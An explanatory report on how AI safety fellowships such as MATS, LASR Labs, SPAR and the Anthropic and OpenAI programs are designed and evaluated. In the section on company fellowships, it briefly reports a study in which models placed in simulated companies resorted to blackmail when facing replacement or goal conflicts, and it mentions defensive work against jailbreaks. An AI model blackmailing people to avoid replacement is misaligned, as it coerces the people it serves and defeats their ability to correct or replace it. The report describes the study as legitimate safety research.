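# Design choices in AI safety fellowship programs and their tradeoffs

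## What an AI safety fellowship is and what its organizers can choose

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-length program in which someone entering the field carries out a research project under an experienced researcher, with organized support for both. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of its questions are technical, such as what a model can do, how it works internally, and how people could keep control of a model whose goals differ from theirs. Others concern laws, institutions and the conduct of AI companies, and fellowships exist for both kinds.

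A participant is called a *fellow*. A *mentor* is an experienced researcher who guides a fellow's project and usually has a job elsewhere, such as at an AI company, university, or government institute. The fellows in one run of a program make up a *cohort*.

### The main programs

MATS pairs fellows with mentors in Berkeley, California, and in London, to work on subjects ranging from machine learning experiments to biosecurity. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, also in Berkeley, brings fellows to a research center where many of the mentors belong to organizations that may later hire the fellows. Pivotal gives each fellow an external mentor and a desk in a shared London office. LASR Labs, in the same office, puts participants in small teams that each write a paper under a mentor. ERA, in Cambridge, England, chooses its fellows first and then finds mentors for them (*About the Fellowship*).

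SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs fellows, whom it calls "mentees", with mentors for part-time, remote projects. AI Safety Camp also runs online, and its teams form around projects that their leaders propose. PIBBSS recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy and pairs them with AI safety mentors. The organization that runs it is now called PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence).

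Two AI companies run their own fellowships. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers pitch projects to fellows, who choose among them and shape them. OpenAI announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot for researchers from outside the company (OpenAI, 2026).

People in the field also use the word "fellowship" for programs that don't focus on research. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, distinguishes research-focused programs such as ERA, Pivotal, MATS and PIBBSS from Tarbell, which trains journalists, and Talos, which prepares people for policy work in Europe.

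### How a fellowship differs from a course, a job and a PhD

A fellow works on a question that nobody has settled, and may find out after some weeks that it was a bad question, whereas the teacher of a course already knows the answers. The *Announcement* from Iliad, an organization for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), invites applications to both a taught intensive and a fellowship of individual mentored research. Most fellowships contain some teaching, but MATS advises people who mainly want structured coursework or a credential to reconsider applying.

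A job is open-ended, and the employer usually lets its staff use its tools. The difference between a job and a fellowship is clearest in company fellowships, where the mentor may be a regular employee but the fellow remains an outsider. OpenAI offers its fellows credits for using its models through the public interface but rules out access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows likewise work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces.

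Unlike a PhD, which takes years and ends in a degree, a fellowship leaves fellows with the work they produced and, if things went well, a reference from their mentor. MATS compares its admissions process to applying to PhD supervisors, since applicants choose researchers whose agendas interest them, but the program is independent of UC Berkeley and does not issue student cards.

Many fellows are partway through a PhD. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that almost half of that cohort were students of some kind, 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, and 3% had no college education. (A *retrospective* is an organizer's published review of a finished cohort, usually based on surveys.) LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists who had never worked on AI safety. Formal requirements tend to be light. ERA,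 for example, requires only that fellows be 18 or older. Admission can still be competitive, and MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for its Winter 2023-24 cohort.

### One fellow's path, and the organizer's choices along it

The organizers of a fellowship decide how to match fellows with mentors, how long the program lasts, whether it is full-time, and where it takes place. They also decide what the program pays for, who picks the research question, whether fellows work alone or in teams, how much teaching and staff help they get, what they must hand in, how many fellows to admit, and what happens after the program ends.

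Organizers can ask applicants to choose mentors before admission or match them afterward. MATS applicants first choose broad research areas and then *streams*, which are groups of fellows working under one mentor or mentoring team. Each stream has its own application. One applicant logged 22 hours on applying to MATS, including 13 on stream-specific questions (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). Applicants who are accepted then know who their mentor is likely to be. ERA, which describes itself as "talent-first", makes offers first, and its staff then work with fellows on a project idea and a mentor match. In 2025, Pivotal switched from matching fellows after selection to asking them to apply to particular mentors, so that projects would have a clear scope from the start. It still offered to match applicants who preferred that.

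Once Ruth is accepted, she has to work out whether she can take part. The *core phase*, the main fixed period of the program, may be full-time, in which case she quits her job or asks for leave, or it may fit into evenings and weekends. It may happen in an office in Berkeley or on video calls. Organizers don't fully control how these choices interact. For example, MATS sometimes lets an exceptional candidate take part half-time, but not one who needs a J-1 visa, the American visa for exchange visitors, to work from Berkeley.

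Organizers also choose what funding to offer. A *stipend* pays a fellow's living costs. A *compute budget* is separate money or credits for running and training AI models, and some experiments can't be done without one. Some organizers add housing, meals and flights. AI Safety Camp had no funds for stipends when it invited project leaders for its 2026 run.

Ruth's first real task is *scoping*, which means turning an interest into a question she can answer in the time she has. How much of this she does herself depends on the organizer, and at MATS it depends on the mentor. In the autumn 2026 MATS streams, the mentors of a project on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. A biosecurity mentor lets the fellow pick almost any project in or near the field, if the mentor agrees. In the stream that Anthropic researchers run together, mentors pitch projects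 and fellows spend about a week trying some out before anyone states a preference. Fellows at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, have even more say. According to GovAI's job description *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, they spend the opening weeks exploring which project would be most valuable, with advice from staff, and then carry it out.

Ruth may share the project with other fellows. At LASR Labs, she would work on it with two or three teammates and answer to them as well as to the supervisor. Most MATS fellows have their own project, though some collaborate within their stream.

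After that the weeks look much alike. Ruth runs experiments, or reads and writes, and talks to her mentor about once a week, with messages in between. In many programs she also meets a *research manager*, a program employee separate from her mentor who follows her progress, obstacles and plans. In another job description, GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, the research manager makes sure that fellows set goals and timelines and have support in meeting them, including in their job search, while the supervisor gives feedback on the work itself. Outside these meetings, the organizer can run seminars, workshops and social events, or leave Ruth to work on her own.

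A *milestone* is a required piece of work with a deadline. MATS sets two: a research plan or proposal, and then a poster at a closing symposium. OpenAI expects a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Pivotal mostly receives papers but also accepts a policy report or a series of blog posts.

Ruth's experience also depends on the size of her cohort. Pivotal planned a cohort of about 25 for summer 2026, which is small enough for her to know everybody. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so a mentee there could finish without meeting most of the others.

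When the core phase ends, Ruth can apply for an *extension* if the program offers one. This is a further funded or supported period open to some fellows. MATS decides these applications on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, so the research plan Ruth wrote earlier counts toward the decision. Without an extension, she looks for a safety job, seeks a grant, starts an organization, goes to graduate school or returns to her work in payments. The organizer decides how much help she gets with this. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* has a team that helps fellows move into full-time roles, and it offers services for those who want to start an organization.

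At some point, Ruth fills in a survey. The hardest thing to learn from it is the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to her without the program or under a different design. When Rocket and colleagues asked MATS fellows at the start of the winter program what they would most likely have done instead, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own, without a mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else.

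### Mentor time, money and the fellow's time

Mentors, money and hours are all in short supply, so an organizer can't give every fellow the best of everything. Most design choices use more of one of these resources to save another.

Few people can guide this kind of research, and they have research of their own to do. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors where they would have found the time for one more fellow, and 95% said they would have taken it from their own projects. MATS regarded mentor time as its "limiting constraint", so it preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. Mentors also limit the help they offer. One mentor in the autumn 2026 MATS program says "I will not debug code" and offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy.

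The number of places in a fellowship is the budget left after fixed costs, divided by the cost per fellow. In the winter of 2023-24, MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It had lowered the stipend after the previous program, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that the lower stipend made room for about 18 more fellows.

The fellow's own time is the easiest of the three to forget, since the organizer doesn't pay for all of it. A core phase has a fixed number of working hours, so seminars, practice talks and job interviews leave less time for research. A full-time fellow has also given something up to be there, perhaps a salary or progress on a thesis.

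A mentor with two hours a week can give an hour each to two fellows with separate projects, or give both hours to four fellows who share one project. The second option lets the program take twice as many fellows with the same mentor, but the program must pay four stipends instead of two, and each fellow owns a quarter of a project. Hiring a research manager costs money but frees mentor time, if the manager can take over some of the mentor's work. Writing out the research question before the program begins may save the fellow weeks, but it takes the mentor an afternoon or more.

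### Four aims

Whether any of these tradeoffs is worth making depends on the program's purpose. Fellowships serve four aims, and most organizers have more than one.

The first is to train researchers. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS tries to select for and develop depth in a specialist field, breadth across AI safety, and *research taste*, which is judgment about which questions are worth pursuing, how to test them and when to stop.

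Producing finished research can be a goal in itself. LASR Labs makes it the main goal and requires a paper from every team, contrasting itself with programs that focus on individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

Some organizers think mainly about hiring. Constellation wants Astra to place people in full-time safety roles and to help others start new organizations. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to learn how programs like its own could better prepare people for existing jobs. Anthropic seems to want both papers and recruits, since it asks its fellows to aim for public outputs and has hired many of them afterwards.

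The last aim is to let people test their personal fit for research before they commit to it as a career. This aim appears among the purposes in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)*, a listing for prospective applicants. Success is hard to measure because a fellow who learns that she dislikes research and returns to her old job has achieved this aim, but a count of alumni who stayed in the field would treat her as a failure.

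Suppose Ruth's mentor gives her a well-scoped question on the first day. This helps her finish research, because she can start experiments that week on a question an expert has already judged worth asking. But it is poor training, because she doesn't practice choosing a question, which is the part that calls for taste. The organizers of LASR Labs emphasize papers, but they also think the choice of question is often the highest-leverage decision in a project. They give fellows a preliminary week to criticize a handful of candidate projects before the teams form, and nobody writes any of the paper during that week.

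## The main program models and the case for each

Most AI safety fellowships fit one of four models: in-person individual mentorship (MATS, Astra, Pivotal and ERA), papers written in teams (LASR Labs), part-time remote projects (SPAR), and fellowships run by AI companies (Anthropic and OpenAI).

These programs share a lot of people, including staff, mentors and fellows. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it, has written that former MATS staff relaunched Astra and manage Anthropic's outside safety partnerships. Anthropic researchers mentor fellows at MATS and in Anthropic's own program. One member of ERA's summer 2026 cohort had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS.

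### Individual mentorship in person

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Fellows work full-time on a research project for ten to twelve weeks. They meet with a mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually with a research manager every week as well. Mentors decide much of the rest. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, work from its offices and often get two or three hours a week with their mentor. In a stream on pandemic modeling, the mentor expects a postdoc or PhD student from the same research group to help the fellow every week too.

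A *theory of change* is an account of how a program's activities should lead to the result its organizers want. MATS's theory is that adding capable people to the field will lower the risk of catastrophe from AI. Fellows spend a few months learning from a senior researcher, then join a safety organization, start one, or continue independently. The senior researchers should also benefit, by getting help with their own research and some practice at supervising. MATS handles the funding, housing, offices and logistics that might otherwise have stopped them from taking on fellows. Rocket and colleagues put mentors' average improvement in mentoring ability during the winter 2023-24 program at 18%, though it's hard to say what that percentage means.

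MATS selects for and tries to develop depth, breadth and taste, which Rocket and colleagues define fairly precisely. Depth includes enough technical ability to do new work in the specialist field. Breadth includes knowledge of useful results from different subfields and the ability to review a literature. Taste includes measuring progress, presenting findings and weighing the risk of making AI more dangerous.

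Winter fellows thought they had gained more in breadth (1.93 points on a ten-point scale) than in depth (1.53) or taste (1.35). Self-ratings are weak evidence, but the order makes sense. Fellows can learn who is working on what from a few weeks of seminars and lunches, but they probably develop taste by seeing projects through and finding out which ones were worthwhile.

MATS picks its mentors first and then picks fellows to suit them. It does this partly because funders care who the mentors are, and funding determines how many fellows MATS can afford. But the main reason Rocket and colleagues give is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research. When choosing a mentor, MATS considers how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, whether it could open up a new approach, and how much the person has done as a researcher and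 supervisor. It also considers what the mentor would do without MATS, since a researcher who already has access to PhD students or a company's recruiters may gain little from the program.

A mentor's value to a program depends on who the other mentors are. Two mentors may add less than the sum of their separate contributions if their agendas are similar, or more if their work is complementary. MATS therefore tries to assemble a portfolio of research directions, some of which could succeed even if others fail. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund that accepts many theories of change at once.

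In practice, one research area has sometimes dominated the portfolio. Of the fellows' presentations at the end of the winter 2023-24 program, 52% featured interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. MATS planned to reduce that share and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. By autumn 2026 it had seven tracks, including one for biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations.

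MATS also thinks that impact is *long-tailed*, meaning a small number of fellows will account for most of what the program achieves. If so, finding one exceptional applicant matters more than raising the average a little, and a demanding application is worthwhile even though it discourages some promising people. Winter mentors saw large differences in potential. They thought 77% of the fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a safety research organization.

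Identifying exceptional people before they start is much harder. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of applications to five cohorts, found that the information in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard programming test was a worse predictor. In winter 2023-24, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants, but over three later cohorts the scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated fellows' work. Some of this would happen in any highly selective program, because small differences in programming skill stop mattering once everyone admitted can program well. Mentor ratings also don't measure impact. Still, MATS's selection process is a fairly imprecise way to find a handful of outliers.

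MATS has continued to revise how it selects applicants. For summer 2026 it moved the early rounds from the separate streams to a central process, in which a language model graded applications against set criteria. About 2,200 people applied, and roughly 600 reached the last round, where each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS then made about 120 offers. Mentors still make the final choice, but from a list that MATS has already narrowed. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has used a more direct method. Before the winter 2023-24 program, he admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and, after seeing them work, took ten of them on to the research phase.

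Astra has the same basic arrangement, lasts five months, and puts more emphasis on the surroundings. Constellation's research center in Berkeley gets more than 300 visitors a week, and fellows share meals and seminars with them. Fellows in the empirical stream do machine learning research, while the strategy and governance stream is for people who can handle problems that nobody has scoped yet. Constellation argues that fellows who spend months among possible employers and collaborators will end up in important jobs or start something themselves. For example, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. The AI Futures Project grew out of the same collaboration. Aryan Bhatt, a former fellow, now runs a team at Redwood Research and has returned to Astra as a mentor. Constellation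 chose these examples to advertise the program, so they don't show how common such outcomes are.

Pivotal Research puts more emphasis on the pairing of fellow and mentor. It tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can matter more than their overall background. Each fellow meets weekly with the mentor and separately with a research manager, who helps with scoping, obstacles and career plans. Fellows keep ownership of their research, and strong projects can continue for up to six months after the nine-week core phase.

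ERA, by contrast, chooses fellows before matching them with mentors, which may help explain who is in the program. Of the 24 people listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, 17 are working on AI governance or related technical questions. They include a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office, a policy specialist who spent nearly a decade at the United Nations Development Programme, and a lawyer with criminal prosecution experience who is studying when companies should be criminally liable for dangerous AI. A program that started from a list of available mentors might have had no one to supervise that last project. The drawback is that ERA may offer someone a place and then struggle to find the right mentor.

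One objection to such selective admissions is that the applicants most likely to do important work are also the most likely to have entered AI safety on their own. A fellowship could therefore get credit for careers they would have had anyway.

Kidd replies that MATS prioritizes speeding up people who are already heading for the field over converting others to it. He argues that researchers take a long time to train, that many drop out along the way, and that some of what they need to learn is hard to write down and passes only through apprenticeship to a small group of mentors. He says many of the applicants MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers, and some have safety experience but can't find anything better to do. On this view, without MATS, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

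The winter survey provides some support for Kidd's view. Only 13% of fellows thought that without MATS they would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable element of the program. Most fellows therefore got something important that they hadn't expected to get elsewhere, though they can only guess how much time it saved them.

Critics raised other objections in 2023, when they accused programs of this kind of growing the field too fast. MATS replied to three of them, including the concern that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop examining basic assumptions. It answered that fellows own their projects, spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors, and have to explain in a written plan which threat they are addressing and how the project would help. It also mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups,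 told them to "download but don't defer", and let several of them change mentors. These measures are sensible, but a fellow who wants an extension needs the mentor's endorsement, and one who wants a job will probably want a reference, so fellows still have a reason to keep their mentors happy.

Another worry was that fellows would end up making AI more capable instead of safer. MATS thought most of them would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It also guessed that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety research was worth adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, partly because so many capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. MATS didn't show how it arrived at that ratio. If MATS is right that its best fellows are exceptional, one who moved into capabilities work could advance capabilities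 much more than the typical researcher the ratio assumes.

The third complaint was that there weren't enough jobs. MATS pointed to alumni who had started organizations that were hiring, and expected more employers and funders to arrive as interest in AI grew. It also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or gained skills for a later move. The worry looks more serious now than it did then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, while Kidd estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Some people appear in the first figure more than once because they do several fellowships, and others will go back to a degree. Even so, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ the rest.

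### One paper per team at LASR Labs

LASR Labs organizes its program around writing a paper. Its next cohort will work full-time in London for 13 weeks from January 2027, in teams of three or four, each with a mentor (LASR's term is "supervisor"). Each team spends the first week comparing possible projects, then has 12 weeks to write a paper and either submit it to a conference or workshop or release it as a preprint.

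LASR Labs cites the rigor that a full-time team can reach, and group accountability, as differences from programs built on individual mentorship. Four people working for 12 weeks put 48 weeks of work into one question, about what one researcher does in a year. They can run more controls than a lone fellow and check each other's code. LASR teams had three papers in the main program of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and the organizers chose one for an oral presentation.

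LASR also thinks a paper helps the people who write it. It targets applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and offers them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Fellows elsewhere seem to lack this. At the end of the winter 2023-24 MATS program, over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

However, a paper with four fellows' names on it is weaker evidence about any one of them. An employer can't easily tell from it who had the idea and who fixed the plots, and will have to ask the supervisor. A team that has to produce a paper in 12 weeks also has a reason to choose a question that is sure to yield one, and to keep working on a question that has turned out to be dull.

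LASR's opening week partly addresses the second problem, and LASR has lately emphasized this side of the program more. In 2025, LASR Labs recommended itself to people who were open to many kinds of project, wanted to write an academic paper and liked working in a team. For 2027, it has added people who want to develop research taste and people who want to learn to automate parts of their research. But LASR also says that learning which projects are promising often takes many years, so one week is only a start.

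### Part-time and remote at SPAR

SPAR projects typically take 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, so someone with a full-time job could try research in the evenings without quitting. The program accepts undergraduates, graduate students and professionals. It doesn't require research experience, and SPAR says that many successful mentees have had none.

A SPAR mentor proposes a project, decides what to ask applicants, and chooses how many mentees to take, if any. SPAR expects the mentor to spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising them. Its staff advertise the project, handle the administration and require regular written reports from the mentees. Funding of up to $30,000 per project is available by application for expenses such as computing. The three-month program ends with a Demo Day that safety organizations attend.

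Programs can recruit relatively junior mentors. SPAR usually looks for the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Professors, postdocs and professional researchers can propose any project within SPAR's subjects, while junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing work. Someone can therefore finish a MATS fellowship and mentor at SPAR a few months later.

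SPAR's main advantage is probably that it adds to the supply of mentor time, by letting junior researchers learn to supervise on small projects where mistakes do little harm. MATS treats mentor time as its main constraint and competes for the hours of people who are already busy. SPAR says that its mentees get to explore research in a structured setting, its mentors get more done and gain experience managing research, and both finish with concrete work to show employers.

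A program like SPAR may also be a good way to find people to work with again or hire. Applications predict fairly little about how a fellow will do, at least at MATS, but a SPAR mentor can judge someone by three months of actual work. Many SPAR mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them.

The weakness is that mentees may get little research time and a mentor who has never supervised anyone. At five hours a week, a mentee works about 65 hours in total, less than two full-time weeks. That's enough to find out what reading papers and running a few experiments is like, but hardly enough to find out whether one is good at research. Someone frustrated by a neglected project could also wrongly conclude that research doesn't suit them and give up. SPAR's rules guard against the worst of these problems. Mentors have to propose projects that fit into three months of part-time work,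 and the written reports should show when a project has stalled.

Almost anybody may apply, but each mentor decides whom to accept, and SPAR warns that popular projects fill up fast. A remote program also can't support some kinds of research. SPAR accepts biosecurity projects, for example, but typically not ones that involve laboratory work.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on experimental questions that match the company's research priorities, with Anthropic researchers as mentors. Anthropic says it cares much more about whether applicants can do research than about their credentials, and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

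Fellows get to work on problems that people inside a leading AI company think are urgent, and the company can use what they find. One early fellow developed a quick way to respond to new *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The method blocks a whole class of attacks after its users have seen only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its protections for models it considered more dangerous. Outsiders can use some of the fellows' work too. For example, one group released the code for a method that partly traces the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

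The fellowship can also lead directly to a job. More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. An employer learns much more about a fellow from four months of working together than from an interview, and the fellow has the same time to assess the employer.

The first fellows in OpenAI's pilot started on September 14, 2026 and will finish on February 5, 2027. They have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. The company wants research on subjects such as safety evaluation, privacy, serious misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and it invited social scientists as well as computer scientists to apply. OpenAI says it wants to support independent research and develop the next generation of safety researchers.

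Calling this research "independent" is questionable because the company has a stake in the results. A mentor who works for OpenAI or Anthropic may sincerely want to know how its models could go wrong and still not think to propose the project that would embarrass the company most. A fellow who hopes to be hired also has a reason not to suggest it. When a company hires its best fellows, they are no longer available to the government institutes and nonprofits that check its work.

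The published record is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the program, and some of it is unflattering to the industry. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from different developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Outsiders can often check company fellows' findings because the fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, but they can't tell from publications which projects nobody proposed.

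A fellow who wants an Anthropic mentor can also get one through MATS. MATS's Anthropic stream works much like Anthropic's own program, and its fellows often go on to jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. The stream is slightly at odds with MATS's principle that mentors who already have a good source of recruits need its help less, which MATS stated before Anthropic had its own fellowship. But fellows at MATS have a research manager who doesn't work for Anthropic, and they live and eat with people from other streams who may think Anthropic's whole approach is mistaken.

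### Where the models disagree

| Model | Unit of work | Place | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mentorship (MATS, Astra, Pivotal, ERA) | Usually one fellow's project under a mentor | Berkeley, London or Cambridge | Develop researchers and speed them into safety careers |
| Team paper (LASR Labs) | One paper by three or four fellows | London | Produce finished research that also helps fellows get hired |
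| Part-time and remote (SPAR) | A mentor's project, with as many mentees as the mentor wants | Online | Let people try research, and let junior researchers try mentoring |
| Company fellowship (Anthropic, OpenAI) | A project under company researchers | Berkeley, London or remote (Anthropic); Berkeley or remote (OpenAI) | Advance safety research and bring new people into it |

These programs differ less in location than the table suggests. MATS allows some remote work if the mentor agrees, and both AI companies accept remote fellows. All of the programs aim to give fellows regular contact with a mentor and have them produce something by the end.

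The programs differ much more on how many people to admit. If a few people account for most of the impact and a program can identify them, it should give them the best mentors and reject nearly everyone else. The evidence from MATS's applications makes it doubtful that programs can identify them. That strengthens the case for cheap programs like SPAR, where many people can show what they can do before anyone spends a lot of money or a senior researcher's time on them.

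Programs also differ in whether they settle the mentor, the fellow or the paper first. MATS has its mentors in place before it selects fellows, while ERA makes offers to fellows before it has chosen its mentors. LASR Labs decides that every team will write a paper before it selects the team's members.

The difference between LASR and MATS would be clearest if a participant realized in the sixth week that the project's question was a bad one. A MATS fellow who then dropped the project would be showing taste, as MATS defines it. A LASR team would still have a paper to submit, and the other members might not agree that the question was bad.

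Finally, in the company programs, the mentor's employer also runs the fellowship. The company can offer mentors who know its problems well, and perhaps a job afterward. The advantage of an outside organizer is that it can give the fellow someone to talk to who has no stake in whether the findings reflect well on the company.

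## What program retrospectives measure and how far they can be trusted

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements between programs, but most of what organizers publish comes from asking fellows and mentors what they thought. MATS publishes more than most programs, and its retrospective on the winter 2023-24 program, by Rocket and colleagues, is a good example because it uses nearly all the usual evaluation methods. Of the program's 63 fellows, 56 completed the final survey, a high response rate that organizers rarely achieve once fellows have gone home.

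### Satisfaction ratings and the net promoter score

The winter fellows rated how likely they were to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague at 9.2 out of 10 on average. Organizers often convert these ratings into a *net promoter score*, which companies use to track customer loyalty. The score is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 6 or below (detractors). The winter fellows' score was +74, which means that at least 74% of those who answered gave a 9 or a 10.

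Because of the cutoffs, a small difference in answers can change the score a lot. Ten fellows who all answer 8 produce a score of 0, and ten who all answer 9 produce +100, though the second group is only slightly happier. In a small group, one person's answer can also shift the score substantially. The mentors' score was +37 and included one answer of 2, which Rocket and colleagues suspected was unrelated to the program's quality. With about 20 mentors, changing that answer to a 9 would add ten points.

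Rocket and colleagues thought a score of +74 indicated a very successful program. The score is decent evidence that fellows were happy, and +10 would have been a warning, but it's almost useless for choosing between designs. A fellow who answers 10 is rating the mentor, the housing, the new friends and being paid to do research in Berkeley all at once, usually without having tried another program. There's also hardly any room above 9.2 to show an improvement.

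Questions about separate parts of the program are more useful, but they can miss improvements. MATS asked fellows how much of the program's total value came from the office, the seminars, the mentor and so on. That winter it used all of Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, for offices as well as housing, and fellows rated the office about the same as earlier alumni had. Rocket and colleagues pointed out that the office may still have improved, because its share of the value wouldn't have changed if everything else in the program had improved too.

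### Self-rated skills and mentor ratings

MATS also asked fellows to rate their own skills from 1 to 10 at the beginning and end of the program, and explained what the numbers meant. For research taste, a 1 meant needing a lot of guidance about direction, a 5 meant noticing when you were stuck but not necessarily knowing where to go next, and a 10 meant being ready to lead a research team. Besides breadth, depth and taste, fellows rated their theory of change, meaning their understanding of how AI could cause harm and how their own research would help. Their ratings rose least for theory of change, by 1.25 points on average, and most for breadth, by 1.93.

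These descriptions are much better than bare numbers, but each skill has its own scale. A 10 for breadth meant being able to pass for an insider at any major alignment organization, while a 10 for depth meant being world class. Nobody knows whether a point on one scale takes as much learning as a point on another, so the ranking of the four gains is only weak evidence about what MATS teaches best.

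Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the beginning. Rocket and colleagues suggested that they may have found out how much they hadn't known. A fellow who learns a great deal may also judge themselves more harshly, so their ratings can hide a real gain. But people like to think they've spent ten weeks well, which pushes ratings up, and it's hard to say which bias is larger.

The more basic problem is that people also learn outside the program. A PhD student who had stayed in the lab that winter would have improved at something too. Without ratings from similar people who didn't attend, an organizer can't tell how much of any gain came from the program, let alone from its length or its seminars.

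Mentors may judge fellows more accurately than fellows judge themselves, but the winter mentors rated fellows only once, halfway through the program, so their ratings can't measure improvement. They had also picked these fellows themselves, which gave them a reason to be generous. Their average ratings were 7.4 for depth, 7.2 for taste, 7.0 for theory of change and 6.9 for breadth.

Mentors probably don't distinguish between the four skills. According to *MATS fellow selection*, which covers later cohorts, one underlying factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect, though the skills may also really go together. Either way, organizers probably couldn't use mentors' taste ratings to tell whether a longer program improved taste in particular.

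In the same analysis, ratings averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 in four successive cohorts, and its companion page *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists 76 to 106 evaluations for each. The average didn't visibly rise when MATS began to centralize its admissions. The change may have made no difference to the quality of fellows, or mentors may judge each cohort by what they've come to expect from MATS, which would keep the average near 7 however good the fellows became.

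This analysis is unsigned, dated May 2026, and published on a website separate from MATS's own. The author had access to applications, mentor evaluations and internal reviews, and recommends changes to MATS's autumn 2026 admissions, so they probably work at or with MATS, though this is unconfirmed. The analysis includes no statement that MATS approved it.

It also has errors. According to the text on its page about a survey that MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, alumni credited professional connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills. But the table on that page puts skills first, with 32 mentions against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections. The table also places all 18 respondents from one cohort at a frontier AI company and 94% of them at an AI safety organization, which is hard to believe. The findings about mentor ratings are plausible and fit what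 psychologists would expect, but MATS needs to confirm them.

### Hypothetical grants and publication counts

To value a single part of the program, MATS asked people how large a grant they would have needed instead of that part to be equally well off. It borrowed the question from Lynette Bye, a coach who had used it to review her own work. For research managers, the median answer was $1,000 from fellows and $3,000 from mentors.

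Organizers can compare an answer in dollars with what the service costs, which they can't do with a rating out of 10. But the amount depends on how much money the respondent has. Rocket and colleagues thought mentors might have named larger sums partly because their jobs pay better. The choice between the money and the meetings was also hypothetical, and people are often bad at predicting what they would really choose. Even an accurate answer would measure only the meetings' value to the respondent, which may differ from their value to AI safety.

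Publication counts are less subjective than participants' opinions, but they depend on what a program counts as a publication. In its 2024 *Alumni Impact Analysis*, MATS reported that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the program. The most common type was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. In a later retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, MATS also counted codebases. LASR Labs requires every team to release or submit a paper, so nearly all its participants will have one regardless of how much they learned. Any difference between the two programs' publication rates would therefore mostly reflect what MATS counts and what LASR Labs requires.

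Some alumni might have published anyway. In the alumni analysis, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but MATS didn't report these two very different answers separately. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that they wouldn't have written the paper without MATS could honestly choose "possibly".

### Placement claims side by side

Organizers advertise job placement more than any other result. MATS tells applicants that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. LASR Labs reports 90%, and Constellation reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort. These figures are not directly comparable because they describe different groups of people.

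| Claim | People included | Date | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 78% (2024 survey) | 72 alumni who replied, or 46% of those from the first four programs | Early to mid 2024 | A job or internship in alignment or control (49%), or independent alignment research (29%) |
| MATS, about 80% (2026 recruitment) | "Alumni", with no number or response rate | "Now" | Working "directly" in AI safety or security |
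| LASR Labs, 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts, with no number | Any time since the program | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security |
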